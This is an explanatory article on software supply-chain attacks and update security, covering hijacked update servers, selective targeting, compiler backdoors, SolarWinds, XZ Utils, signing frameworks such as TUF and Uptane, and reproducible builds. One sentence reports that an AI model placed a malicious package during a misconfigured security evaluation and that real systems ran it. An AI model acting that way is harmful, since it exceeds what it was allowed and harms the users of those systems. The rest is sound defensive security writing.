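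AOMEI investigated after the June warning and fixed some possible weaknesses but didn't find the cause, according to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026). It found traces of the intrusion in its logs only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of the tampering. AOMEI says it has since updated the server and seen no more malicious files, but ManageEngine hasn't independently confirmed that the attackers have lost their access.

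No one has published a total number of victims. Google identified affected IT services, telecommunications and higher education organisations in 11 countries. It thinks there were probably more windows than the three it knows of.

### How many machines a short window reaches

The effect of a short window depends on how often machines check for updates. Suppose each machine checks once every *T* minutes, and the starting times are random, so that the checks of the whole fleet are spread evenly over the interval. If the server holds a malicious file for *w* minutes, and *w* is shorter than *T*, the share of machines that check during the window is

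share reached = *w* / *T*

If the window lasts *T* or longer, every machine that is switched on and connected will check at least once. The figures below are illustrative and aren't estimates for cPGuard or Backupper.

| Time between checks (*T*) | 5-minute window | 10-minute window | 70-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 16.7% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 1.4% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
| 24 hours | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

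If each computer checks for updates every six hours, an altered update reaches about 19% of the fleet in 70 minutes and about 1.4% in five minutes. For a program on a million computers, 1.4% is nearly 14,000.

An attacker can also come back. If *k* windows of equal length fall at independent times, a machine escapes all of them with probability (1 − *w*/*T*)^*k*, and so

share reached at least once = 1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)^*k*

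If machines check for updates every six hours, three ten-minute windows of tampering reach about 8% of them. Reaching half would take 25 such windows, or little more than four hours of tampering in total. Spread over several months, that might be hard to notice.

The independence assumption fails if machines check for updates at the same times every day, such as midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. An attacker who opened a window at the same time each day would then keep reaching the same machines, and could reach more by varying the hour. The three confirmed AOMEI windows began at 05:40, 08:33 and 10:35 UTC, though nobody has shown that the attackers chose those times for this reason.

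All forty robots in the imaginary warehouse update at two in the morning rather than at random times, so a five-minute window at two would reach every robot, and one at noon would reach none. A maker can reduce this risk by spreading the checks over the night. Lengthening *T* would also reduce the share that a short window reaches, but it would delay genuine security fixes. A machine that checks every six hours waits three hours for a fix on average, and one that checks daily waits twelve.

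The same arithmetic makes the attacker hard to catch. A researcher who downloads the settings file once an hour has about an 8% chance of hitting a given five-minute window. To be certain of hitting it, they would have to download the file at least every five minutes, from a place where the server sends the same content it sends to victims. This explains why ManageEngine's first requests returned only clean files, and why AOMEI found nothing when it inspected the server until it knew where in the logs to look.

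The number of machines an altered update reaches depends on the size of the fleet as well as the share reached. Earlier in 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a component that many JavaScript programs use to fetch data. Google reports that the registry removed them within three hours, but axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million every three hours at an even rate. The number of infected machines may have been far lower, because many programs are set to use a fixed older version and one computer can download the component many times. Still, Google knew of affected customers in at least 13 countries.

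An attacker who owns the central server can make the window, *w* in the formula, as long as it likes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Google is highly confident that Videostrong, a company that made such boxes, built and ran the backdoor and sold access to criminals, who used it to load their own programs. The malicious code arrived only after a box had started for the first time, so Google's tests of new devices missed it. Because the company controlled *w*, every box that kept checking in would be reached.

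### Spread from machine to machine

Without a central server, an implant has to spread from machine to machine. Stuxnet spread this way, and UniPwn's discoverers described a similar route between robots over Bluetooth.

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number *R*, the average number of new cases that one case causes. A rough version for robots multiplies three quantities:

*R* = machines in range × vulnerable share × success rate

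Suppose an infected robot comes within range of 12 others. Half of them have the flaw, and an attempt to infect a vulnerable robot succeeds 40% of the time. Then *R* = 12 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.4. These figures are illustrative, since there appear to be no published measurements for a real robot fleet.

With *R* at 2.4, the first robot infects 2.4 others on average, and those infect nearly 6 more. After five rounds the total would be about 136 if each infected robot kept meeting 12 robots that no other had reached. That won't happen in a warehouse with forty robots. Only twenty of them are vulnerable, so the implant would start running out of targets by about the third round. To spread further, it needs a link to another site, perhaps a technician's laptop or a robot sent away for repair.

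If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out. In the example, *R* is below 1 when less than 1/4.8 of the robots, or about 20.8%, are vulnerable, so just over 79% must have the patch.

Passing that threshold by a small margin doesn't protect a large fleet very well. When *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot infects an average of about 1/(1 − *R*) robots, including the first. Patching 80% of the fleet gives an *R* of 0.96 and an average outbreak of 25 robots, while patching 90% lowers *R* to 0.48 and the average to about two.

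The success rate is the easiest of the three quantities to underestimate, because robots that charge side by side are in contact every night. If each night's attempt has an independent 40% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in three nights is 78%. That nearly doubles *R*, to 4.7. An implant that could keep trying until it succeeded would have a success rate close to 100%, and almost 92% of the robots would need the patch to stop it from spreading. If the maker has not released a patch, the operator can still reduce the other two quantities, for instance by switching off Bluetooth after set-up or by preventing robots on the same network from contacting each other.

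Evidence from actual robots supports only the first step of this model. Laflamme's two-robot test of UniBLEed showed that one robot can infect another, but it couldn't measure how often attempts would succeed among dozens of moving machines separated by metal shelves and running different firmware versions. Any estimate of *R* for humanoid robots today relies on guesses for at least two of its three factors.

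When infections come from a central server, the maker can stop new ones by securing the server, and can often send a clean version through the same channel, as OPSSHIELD did. If robots infect each other over Bluetooth, securing a server doesn't stop the spread, so the operator has to separate the robots, patch them, or switch them off. A robot that misses the clean-up could reinfect any unpatched neighbour.

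The cPGuard script collected remote login keys and files listing the other machines that a server's administrator had connected to. With both, an intruder could try to log in to machines that had never run cPGuard. OPSSHIELD initially found no sign of malicious activity beyond the backdoor and the data collection, but it described these findings as provisional. The stolen keys would keep working until each customer replaced them.

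### Infecting widely and activating narrowly

Many attackers who could activate an implant on every machine do so on only a few. The best-known example is ShadowHammer, an attack on the computer maker ASUS that the Russian security company Kaspersky made public in March 2019. In 2018, attackers put malicious code into ASUS Live Update, the program that updates the company's laptops. The altered program had a valid ASUS signature and came from ASUS's own servers. Kaspersky found it on about 57,000 of its customers' computers and estimated that it might have reached more than a million.

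The implant did very little on nearly all of these computers. It read each computer's MAC address, an identifier for its network hardware, hashed it and compared the result with a list inside the program. Kaspersky extracted about 600 target addresses from the samples it had collected. If the computer's address matched, the implant downloaded a second malicious program. Otherwise it contacted no server.

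If a million computers were infected, the 600 targets were 0.06% of them. The attackers probably infected the rest because an update service normally sends everyone the same file. They may have known the targets' identifiers but not where those computers were or when they would request an update. By infecting everyone, the attackers could reach the targets without this information and use the implant to identify them.

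Activating the attack on only a few computers also helps hide it. An analyst who ran the altered ASUS program on a test computer would have seen no suspicious connection, since the test computer wasn't on the list. Only the chosen computers received the second program, so few people could have found a copy. The attackers also have limited time. Somebody has to read the stolen files and decide what to do next, and nobody can do this by hand for a million computers.

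The same pattern appeared in 2026 in DAEMON Tools, a program for mounting disk images. Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) reports several thousand infection attempts but further malicious programs on only about a dozen machines. Kaspersky concludes that the attackers were after particular targets, but The Hacker News' *DAEMON Tools Supply Chain Attack Compromises Official Installers with Malware* (2026) quotes the company as unsure whether they wanted to spy or to collect large ransoms.

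The AOMEI attackers also filtered their victims, but seem to have done so mainly to avoid trouble. Their program stopped if the computer was in China, if it couldn't determine the computer's location, or if it found certain security products. It otherwise accepted any computer that happened to check in at the wrong moment. ManageEngine warns against inferring the attackers' nationality from the exclusion of China. They may have wanted to avoid the local police or particular security companies, or to mislead investigators. On 20 July they also used the pop-up channel to make computers send them a hash of the user's Windows password. This required no malicious program, so it could work even on computers where the filter had stopped the installation.

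Attackers can also choose their victims at the server. Microsoft describes an attack on the text editor EmEditor in which the distribution system gave a malicious installer only to selected users. To do this, attackers have to recognise a target from its request, for example by its network address. Because everyone else receives a clean file, researchers have far fewer malicious copies to find.

Which checks can detect an altered update depends on whether the implant or the update server selects the target robots. Suppose all 4,000 robots in a fleet carry an implant that acts only on the forty in one warehouse. A safety inspector who tests 20 robots chosen at random from the fleet has about an 18% chance of including at least one of those forty, and would still have to supply any other trigger, such as a date. But an expert who takes apart the software of any one of the 4,000 could find the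 implant. If the server instead sends the altered update only to the forty, examining the software on the other 3,960 would reveal nothing.

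## What does a signature on an update prove?

If a hijacked server sends an altered file to only forty robots, nobody else has a copy to examine, so those robots have to reject it themselves. Their main defence is checking the maker's signature. A valid signature shows only that someone used the maker's private key to sign that exact file, so a careful update system also checks that the file is up to date and meant for that robot.

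### Signing and checking an update

Suppose the robots' maker has finished version 9 of the software. An engineer copies the file to a computer that has no internet connection and is used only for signing. That computer creates the update metadata for the file and signs the metadata with the private key. The engineer then copies the file, the metadata and the signature to the update server, while the private key stays on the signing computer.

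A robot that checks for updates that night goes through six steps:

1. It downloads the metadata and verifies the signature with the public key that the maker installed at the factory.
2. It checks that the metadata hasn't expired.
3. It compares the robot model with its own, and the release counter with that of the software it is running.
4. It downloads the file, and stops if the file exceeds the stated length.
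5. It hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the metadata.
6. If every check has passed, it installs the file.

Uptane, a standard for vehicle updates, sets out a similar series of checks for a car's computers. A robot will accept expired metadata if an attacker can set its clock back, so Uptane requires a secure source of time. The length limit prevents a server from filling the robot's storage by sending data endlessly.

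The public key doesn't have to be secret, but the robot has to keep it where nobody can replace it. An attacker who swaps in their own public key can sign updates that the robot will accept. In cars, a separate security module on the chip often protects the keys. Medam and Bruce explain in *Automotive HSMs* (2026) that such a module can keep the keys safe even if an attacker fully controls the main processor.

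The counter and the model name help only because the signature covers them. If the maker signed only the software file and sent the version number separately, an attacker could relabel version 7 as version 10.

| Question about the update | What a valid signature shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed it since signing? | Nobody has | Nothing |
| Did the maker approve it? | Someone used the maker's key | Confidence that nobody stole or misused the key |
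| Is it the newest version? | Nothing | A counter and an expiry date in the signed metadata |
| Is it meant for this robot? | Nothing | A model or serial number in the signed metadata |
| Is it harmless? | Nothing | Knowledge of what the software does and how the maker built it |

A signature doesn't prove that anyone at the maker reviewed the update. Many makers automatically sign every file that leaves their build system. If an intruder inserts malicious code during the build, as happened at SolarWinds, the maker signs that code along with everything else.

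### Secure connections, checksums and encryption

Makers sometimes rely on other protections that look like a signature check but leave out the essential part.

A secure connection, the kind behind web addresses that begin with "https", lets the robot confirm that it has reached the maker's server and stops anyone in between from changing the data. But the server has to use its private key for every new connection, so the key must be available on a machine that is always online. An intruder on that machine doesn't have to steal the key, because the server will deliver the malicious file, as happened at AOMEI. The key used to sign updates can stay on a disconnected computer, out of reach of someone who has taken over the server.

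The Update Framework's *Security*, a guide to a widely used design for update systems, also explains that a system relying only on a secure connection depends on a single online key, and that an attacker who obtains this key can compromise the machines that trust it.

A checksum delivered with the file offers no protection if attackers replace both, as they did at AOMEI. It works better if it arrives by another route. In June 2025, Notepad++ (2025) announced that version 8.8.2 of its free text editor for Windows had no Windows code-signing certificate. It advised users to check a separate signature, or at least to compare the download with a published SHA-256 hash. The comparison can expose a bad copy from another site, but it doesn't help if the attacker also controls the page that displays the hash. Users also had to do the check themselves, because the program's automatic updater didn't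 verify signatures.

Encryption keeps an update's contents secret, but it doesn't replace a signature. If a robot decrypts its updates with an ordinary shared key, the robot must contain that key, and anyone who extracts it can decrypt an update, change it and encrypt it again. A robot that checks signatures contains only the public key, which can't produce a new signature.

This mistake caused CVE-2026-1442, the flaw that lets outsiders alter updates for Unitree's robots. According to NVD, Unitree protected its firmware encryption with key material that was available to an attacker "or anyone paying attention". The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, which suggests the mistake was in how the company packages all its updates.

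According to the record, as of February 2026 there was no publicly documented way to subvert the update process and insert malicious firmware without the owner's knowledge, though somebody may have found one since. The flaw lets an attacker make a package that the robot accepts, but they still have to get it onto the robot, perhaps by hijacking a server or persuading the owner to install it.

A maker can encrypt firmware to keep it secret and sign it so that a car can detect changes. Medam and Bruce note that start-up checks in cars usually concentrate on whether the firmware is authentic and unaltered, and that makers may leave it unencrypted. Competitors can then read the firmware, but they can't get the car to run a changed copy.

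### The Notepad++ hijacking

WinGUp, the Notepad++ updater, fetches an XML file from the project's website. The file gives the web address of the newest installer, which WinGUp downloads and runs. In 2025, attackers used this process for months to install malicious programs on selected users' computers.

The attack began in June 2025 with a break-in at the company that hosted the Notepad++ website. According to the developer's statement in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), the attackers redirected certain users to their own servers. Those servers returned the address of a malicious installer. Several independent researchers judged that the attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, which would fit the selective targeting.

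The hosting company unknowingly shut the attackers out of the server on 2 September, when it updated the machine's software during scheduled maintenance. But the attackers still had passwords for the company's internal services and could use them to redirect traffic until 2 December. The outside experts think the attack stopped on 10 November. The developer gives the end date as 2 December, which is the safer assumption for anyone checking an old computer.

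Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, had heard from three organisations with intrusions that seemed to start from Notepad++. Security Affairs' *Notepad++ fixed updater bugs that allowed malicious update hijacking* reports that he suggested that someone could intercept the traffic at an internet provider. The later investigation traced the hijacking to the hosting company instead. Either way, the updater would receive a false address and have no means of recognising it as false.

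The hosting company found no sign that the attackers had targeted its other customers on that server. It thought they might have chosen Notepad++ because they knew its updater did not verify updates adequately. The company had an interest in blaming its customer's software, but NVD also records that versions before 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify the update metadata or the installer.

The project repaired this in stages:

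- Starting with version 8.8.7, the project signed its programs, including the installer, with a certificate from GlobalSign, a recognised certificate company. Some earlier releases had relied on a certificate that the project issued to itself.
- Version 8.8.9, of 9 December 2025, made the updater check the installer's signature and certificate. If the check fails, the updater aborts, according to the release notice from Notepad++ (2025).
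- Version 8.9, of 27 December, stopped using the self-issued certificate. It also began to keep a log of failed checks that users can report, as Notepad++ (2025) announced.
- Version 8.9.2, of February 2026, made the updater verify a signature on the XML file as well.

From December the updater would reject a malicious installer, but until February it didn't verify the file that specified which installer to fetch. In principle, an attacker who controlled that file could still have directed the updater to an old but genuine installer with known flaws.

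The developer, Don Ho, says the two checks together make the update process "effectively unexploitable", according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026). His claim is fair for the 2025 attack, which would now fail at both checks, but too strong in general because neither check would stop someone who stole the signing key or altered the program before the project signed it.

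In *Notepad++ v8.9.2 Release*, the developer, posting as donho, also lists a change that restricts the plugin manager to launching signed programs. Another forum member complained in the same discussion that many users were responding to the hijacking by installing the program without the updater. Those users are safe from a hijacked updater but have to find and install every security fix themselves.

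### Attacks that use genuine files

An attacker who can't forge a signature can still misuse files the maker signed. The Update Framework's guide describes several ways to do this, each with a simple equivalent in the warehouse.

One is the rollback attack, which the release counter blocks.

In a *freeze attack*, an attacker replays old metadata to keep the robots on their current version. For example, the maker has released version 9 with an urgent repair, but the attacker keeps sending the signed metadata for version 8. A counter doesn't prevent this, because the version number never goes down.

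A *mix-and-match attack* combines genuine files that were not meant to run together. Suppose the navigation program in version 9 sends speeds in metres per second, while the motor firmware in version 6 expects centimetres per second. A robot running both would move at a hundredth of the intended speed. If the units were reversed, the firmware would call for a hundred times the intended speed, which could be dangerous.

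An attacker who briefly gains the power to sign metadata can also exploit the defence against rollback by setting the version number very high, which is called a *fast-forward attack*. When the maker regains control and releases version 10, the robots reject it because its number is lower than the attacker's.

### How The Update Framework divides the work

The Update Framework (TUF) grew out of university research around 2009, and companies including Google and Amazon now use it. Its designers assumed that someone would eventually steal a key. To limit what the thief could do with it, they split signing among four roles, each with its own keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes what each role signs.

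| Role | What it signs | What this prevents | Where its key can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Continued trust in a stolen key | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each software file | Altered or unapproved software | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Mix-and-match attacks | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an early expiry date | Long freeze attacks | Online |

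The robot starts each nightly check by downloading the timestamp file, which is tiny. If the snapshot hash in that file matches the one the robot already has, there is nothing new to install. Otherwise, the robot downloads the new snapshot, checks it against the hash, and reads which version of the targets file it lists. The robot then downloads that version and, finally, the software, whose hash and size must match those in the targets file.

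Version numbers block rollback attacks at each level. The robot stores the highest version number it has accepted for each metadata file and rejects anything lower. It also rejects a new snapshot that lists an older version of a targets file or omits a targets file that the previous snapshot listed.

The timestamp's expiry date limits how long a freeze can go undetected. Suppose the maker's server signs a new timestamp every few hours, and each one is valid for a day. If an attacker keeps sending an old one, the robots will accept it only until it expires. The attacker can still block the update after that, because a signature can't guarantee delivery. But the robots can detect the expired timestamp and alert the operator, who could bring them the update on a USB stick.

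A computer has to re-sign the timestamp around the clock, so the timestamp key is kept online and is the easiest of the four to steal. A thief who has only this key can't approve any software, but they can extend the freeze by signing new timestamps for an old snapshot until that snapshot expires. The maker can end the attack sooner by issuing a new root file that replaces the timestamp key.

Replacing the root keys requires more care, since every other key depends on them. Uptane requires enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones to sign the new root file. Each root file's version number must also be exactly one higher than the last, so a robot that has spent a year in storage checks every root file it missed, in order, against the one before. If the snapshot or timestamp keys have changed, the robot discards its old copies of those files, along with any very high version number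 left by a fast-forward attack.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign open-source software, calls the constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design and says the threat it addresses is pretty narrow. Re-signing also creates a new way to fail, because if a maker's signing service is down for longer than the expiry period, it will set off alarms across the whole fleet. It may not be worth the trouble for a program on someone's laptop, but it seems worthwhile for machines that update at night with nobody watching, because otherwise nobody is likely to notice an update that never came.

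### Two repositories for a car

Signing updates is more complicated for a modern car, which can contain more than 100 small computers, called *electronic control units* (ECUs), from many suppliers. Two cars of the same model may have different parts and need different software, so the manufacturer has to decide what each car should install. It wants to automate that decision, which means putting a signing key online.

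Uptane adapts TUF to this problem with two collections of signed metadata. The *Image repository* holds the software files and the metadata used to verify them. According to Uptane, it is controlled mainly by people and updated fairly rarely. The repository is online so that cars can download from it, but its most important signing keys can stay offline because nobody needs them every day.

The *Director repository*, which is mostly automated, chooses the updates for each vehicle. When a car checks in, it sends a signed list of the software on each ECU. The Director compares the list with its database of vehicles, works out which versions are compatible, and signs instructions for that car alone. The instructions name each ECU by an identifier such as its serial number.

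One of the car's computers, the *Primary*, downloads the metadata from both repositories. The car rejects the update unless each file's name, length and hashes match in both. The Image repository's metadata authenticates the file, and the Director's metadata assigns it to this car, so an attacker who controls only one repository can't get a malicious file installed.

A thief with the Director's keys could still withhold updates or order a combination of genuine files that don't work together. The Image repository's metadata can include a release counter to block old versions and a list of compatible hardware to block software meant for a different part. The standard recommends both but doesn't require them, so a manufacturer can comply with Uptane and still leave its cars open to rollback by whoever controls the Director.

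Protection in the other direction depends on how the Director selects files, which the standard largely leaves to the manufacturer. If it automatically selects the newest file in the Image repository, an attacker who can sign a malicious file there only has to wait for the Director to select it. The two repositories are independent safeguards only if the Director also requires other evidence that a release is genuine, such as an engineer's confirmation.

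Uptane allows ECUs that are too weak to check everything to perform *partial verification*, in which they check only the Director's instructions and rely on the Primary for the comparison. An attacker who had taken over both the Director and the Primary could send such an ECU any software. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to pay for a more capable chip in an ECU that controls the brakes.

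Uptane's scope also excludes malware inside a package that the manufacturer has signed, attacks on the build system, and programming an ECU through the car's diagnostic connection. A manufacturer could protect its over-the-air updates perfectly and still have a brake controller that accepts unsigned firmware from a workshop tool.

Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026), in *zk-ScalHard*, tested Uptane's reference software for a car with 100 ECUs. The car's report to the Director was 98.6 kilobytes, and verifying it took about 15 seconds. These figures may be higher than in practice, since the paper promotes a rival design and reference software is rarely built for speed. The report is small compared with most firmware files, but at that speed, verifying reports from a million cars would take more than 4,000 hours of computing for every round of check-ins.

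Uptane has had flaws as well. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies that used automated tools to search Uptane's design for weaknesses. In 2024, Lorch and colleagues rediscovered all five vulnerabilities then known and found six more, which the standard's maintainers acknowledged. These findings are a reason to follow the current version of the standard, and they show how hard it is to find such mistakes by reading a specification.

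### How many keys a thief needs

Uptane's comparison means that an attacker needs keys from two places. TUF and Uptane can also require several signatures within a single role, which is called *threshold signing*. In a two-of-three arrangement, three people each have a key, and the robot accepts an update only if it is signed with at least two of the keys.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft over some period, and the thefts are independent. With a single key, an attacker can sign updates with a probability of 5%. With two of three, they need to steal exactly two keys or all three. If *p* is the chance of losing one key to a thief,

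chance of forgery = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.05, this is 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.725%. The extra keys have made forgery about seven times less likely.

Requiring more signatures further reduces the risk of forgery, but it also raises the risk that the maker can't sign its own updates. Keys get lost, and the people who hold them leave or fall ill. In the table, each key is also assumed to have an independent 5% chance of being unavailable when the maker needs it.

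| Signatures required | Thief can forge an update | Maker can't sign an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |

Requiring all three keys gives the best protection against theft, but the maker would be unable to sign an update about one time in seven, which is a serious problem if the update is an urgent safety repair. Requiring any two of the three reduces both risks compared with relying on a single key.

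All of this assumes that stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal another. If the maker keeps all three keys on one server, and an intruder has a 5% chance of breaking into it, the chance of forgery is 5% again. The robot still counts two valid signatures and cannot detect that both keys came from the same server.

Partial dependence between the keys also removes much of the protection. Suppose the three keys are in separate buildings on the same brand of security device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the device exposes all of them. The total chance of forgery rises from 0.725% to about 1.7%, most of it from the shared flaw. The maker would reduce the risk more by buying a second brand of device than by adding a fourth and fifth key.

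Threshold signing also depends on the signers checking what they sign. If three engineers each approve whatever the build system sends them, an intruder in that system can get a malicious update signed without stealing any of their keys.

### What the UniSUF proof covers

Researchers use formal verification to look for attacks that a designer might not think to test for. They write a mathematical model of the update system and state exactly what should never happen, and a program then searches for any sequence of messages that would make it happen. Hagen and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, did this for UniSUF, a vehicle update design that some of them had helped create.

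UniSUF makes a separate package for each car and each update. The package contains keys and instructions for downloading and installing the software, but not the software itself. The supplier signs the software, then UniSUF encrypts it and signs the encrypted file. The car can therefore reject a file with an invalid outer signature before decrypting it, and can check after decryption that the software came from the supplier.

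The researchers modelled this in ProVerif, a program for checking security protocols. ProVerif assumes an attacker who can read, alter and inject messages on any exposed link but can't break the cryptography. In the analysis, the attacker couldn't learn the secret keys or the software's contents, pass off altered material as genuine, reuse a package from one update in another, or make the steps happen in the wrong order. Each package is tied to one car and one update and has an expiry time, which prevents a rollback attack that replays an old package.

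The paper's summary also lists *liveness*, meaning that every update eventually finishes or fails cleanly. Hagen and colleagues explain in the text that they argued for this at the design level and did not prove it mechanically, so it deserves less confidence than the other results.

The UniSUF proof assumes that the car has a trustworthy root certificate from the factory and that only its owner knows each private key. It also assumes that every communication link except one is secure, so an attacker can't read or change messages on the others. Messages can be delayed only for a limited time, which rules out an attacker who blocks an update permanently. Because the proof assumes that keys stay secret, it offers little evidence about what happens after one is stolen. TUF's designers instead assumed that keys could be stolen.

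The model is also much simpler than a car, with one ECU per vehicle, one software supplier and one repository. Because it has only one ECU, a mix-and-match attack between two ECUs can't occur in it. The result may well extend to a real car, but the proof doesn't establish that.

Even a complete proof of the design wouldn't rule out programming mistakes. When Kirk and colleagues tested Uptane in 2023, they found that freeze attacks became possible if an implementation left out the expiry check, which the design calls for. Even a correct implementation would install an implant that the supplier had signed, because UniSUF's requirements cover where the software came from and how it reached the car, but not what it does once it is running.

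## How can anyone tell that signed software matches its source code?

To judge what a signed update does, an expert would want to read its *source code*, the text that programmers write. A program called a *compiler* translates this text into an *executable*, the file of instructions that the machine's processor runs. The maker signs and ships the executable. Someone who tampers with the translation can add an implant to the executable without changing the source code.

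### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed in three steps how a compiler can insert a hidden instruction that no longer appears in any source code.

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code. It can also contain any amount of extra text, which it will copy along with the rest.
2. A compiler can know something that its source code doesn't state. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Suppose they want it to recognise a new symbol for a certain character. They first write the character's number, 11, into the source code, then compile it and install the result. After that they can replace the number with the symbol itself, because the installed compiler already knows what the symbol means. The number is now only in the executable,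 and every compiler passes it on to its successor.
3. An attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source code. One recognises the login program and makes it accept a secret password. The other recognises the compiler itself and inserts both rules again. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes the two rules from the source code. Anyone who later recompiles the compiler from the clean source will get a compiler with both rules in it.

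The same trick could remove the stopping rule from the warehouse robots. The manufacturer's engineers could read every line of source code for the robots and the compiler without finding the cause.

Thompson had actually built such a compiler. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, asked him for the code and ran it on an emulator of the old system. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that the code consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script, both from June 1975. Cox rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and the secret password still worked.

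In the 1970s Thompson let another group at his laboratory obtain the altered compiler. They noticed a problem because a bug made the compiler grow when it compiled itself, and they ended up with a clean copy. According to Thompson, they never found out what had been wrong.

Newer compilers are vulnerable to the same attack. In a thesis, Skrimstad built a self-replicating version for the Go compiler and discussed two real attacks. One was XcodeGhost, which spread through altered copies of Apple's programming tools and added code to iPhone apps. The other, W32/Induc, infected installations of the Delphi programming language, which then put the virus into the programs they compiled. Cox points out that attackers rarely need anything as sophisticated as Thompson's method, and the best-known recent cases support this point.

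### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, added a backdoor to its Orion product without changing the compiler. They installed a program on a build server. When Orion started compiling, the program replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original when the compiler had finished. An engineer who checked the company's *repository*, which holds the official source code and its history, would not have found the backdoor.

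SolarWinds signed the result, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it, beginning in March 2020. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, exposed the backdoor that December. It had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account and traced the intrusion to the Orion update.

The malicious code in XZ Utils came from someone authorized to publish the software. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs included in most Linux distributions (the versions of Linux that various groups assemble and maintain). Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about three years and won its maintainer's trust, according to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that affected SSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux machines remotely.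 Anyone with a particular private key could use the backdoor to run commands on an affected computer.

Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted it was only in the *release archive*, a package of source code that a maintainer prepares for distributions to build from. Andres Freund, the database developer who discovered the attack, explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that the script acted only under certain conditions, including that the build was for a Debian package or for a distribution that uses the RPM format. Freund thinks this condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

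Freund had noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a program that checks how other programs use memory. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first malicious release. Few distributions had by then included the malicious code outside pre-release versions.

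The attacker had already changed the code in version 5.6.1 to remove the Valgrind errors. If the backdoor had also been faster, it might have lasted much longer. Freund had no reason to suspect XZ until he investigated the backdoor's side effects, and FireEye's investigation started from an intrusion rather than a check on the software.

### DAEMON Tools and TeamPCP

The malicious versions of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program, also had valid signatures. From 8 April 2026, the official website distributed installers containing three programs that attackers had altered, all signed by the developer, AVB Disc Soft. Kaspersky identified the malicious installers in early May, after detecting infection attempts in more than 100 countries.

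On most of the computers, the attackers only tried to collect information such as the list of installed software. They used this information to choose about a dozen machines at government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations, where they installed a backdoor. Some of the installation commands contained spelling mistakes that stopped the backdoor from starting, so someone had probably typed them by hand.

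Disc Soft's *Security Incident Affecting DAEMON Tools Lite* says the tampering happened in the company's build environment. NVD's *CVE-2026-8398 Detail* says only that the attackers had access to the build or distribution infrastructure. The valid signatures make the company's account more likely, because attackers who controlled only the download server couldn't have signed the altered programs. Disc Soft released a clean version less than 12 hours after it learned of the problem on 5 May, but it was still looking for the root cause when it published its statement.

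The criminal group TeamPCP targeted tools that companies run in their build systems. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) lists the security scanners Trivy and KICS among the tools the group modified, along with LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. A scanner in a build system can often read the passwords and publishing keys stored there. TeamPCP's malicious versions stole such credentials, which an attacker can use to alter the software of the company they were stolen from. The FBI also describes self-spreading programs that moved across npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

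AI agents have also placed malicious packages during tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had done so in a misconfigured security evaluation, and that real systems had run the package.

### Building the same software twice

The most direct way to detect tampering in a build is to repeat the build somewhere else. In a *reproducible build*, a second party compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings, then compares the hash of the result with the hash of the released file. If the hashes match, nobody altered the software between source code and release, unless the same alteration affected both builds.

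This works only if identical inputs always produce identical files. Compilers often insert the time, the user's name or the folder path into the executable, and a difference in any of these changes the hash. In Cox's experiment, two copies of the compiler made from the same code differed in six bytes because their source files had different names. A maker has to remove such harmless differences before comparing files, because they could otherwise be mistaken for an attack.

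It is now largely possible to check open-source software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the files. Researchers who rebuilt about 710,000 packages from the Nix collection, using snapshots from 2017 to 2023, got identical files for between 69% and 91% of them, and the share rose over time. But few people do such checks. Cox wrote in 2023 that "approximately no one" compares the software in distributions with its source code.

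A reproducible build would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a second, clean server compiling from the repository would have produced Orion without the backdoor. Customers couldn't have made this comparison because the source code was private, so SolarWinds or a third party it trusted would have had to do it. After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in parallel environments and comparing the results. Disc Soft could do the same for DAEMON Tools.

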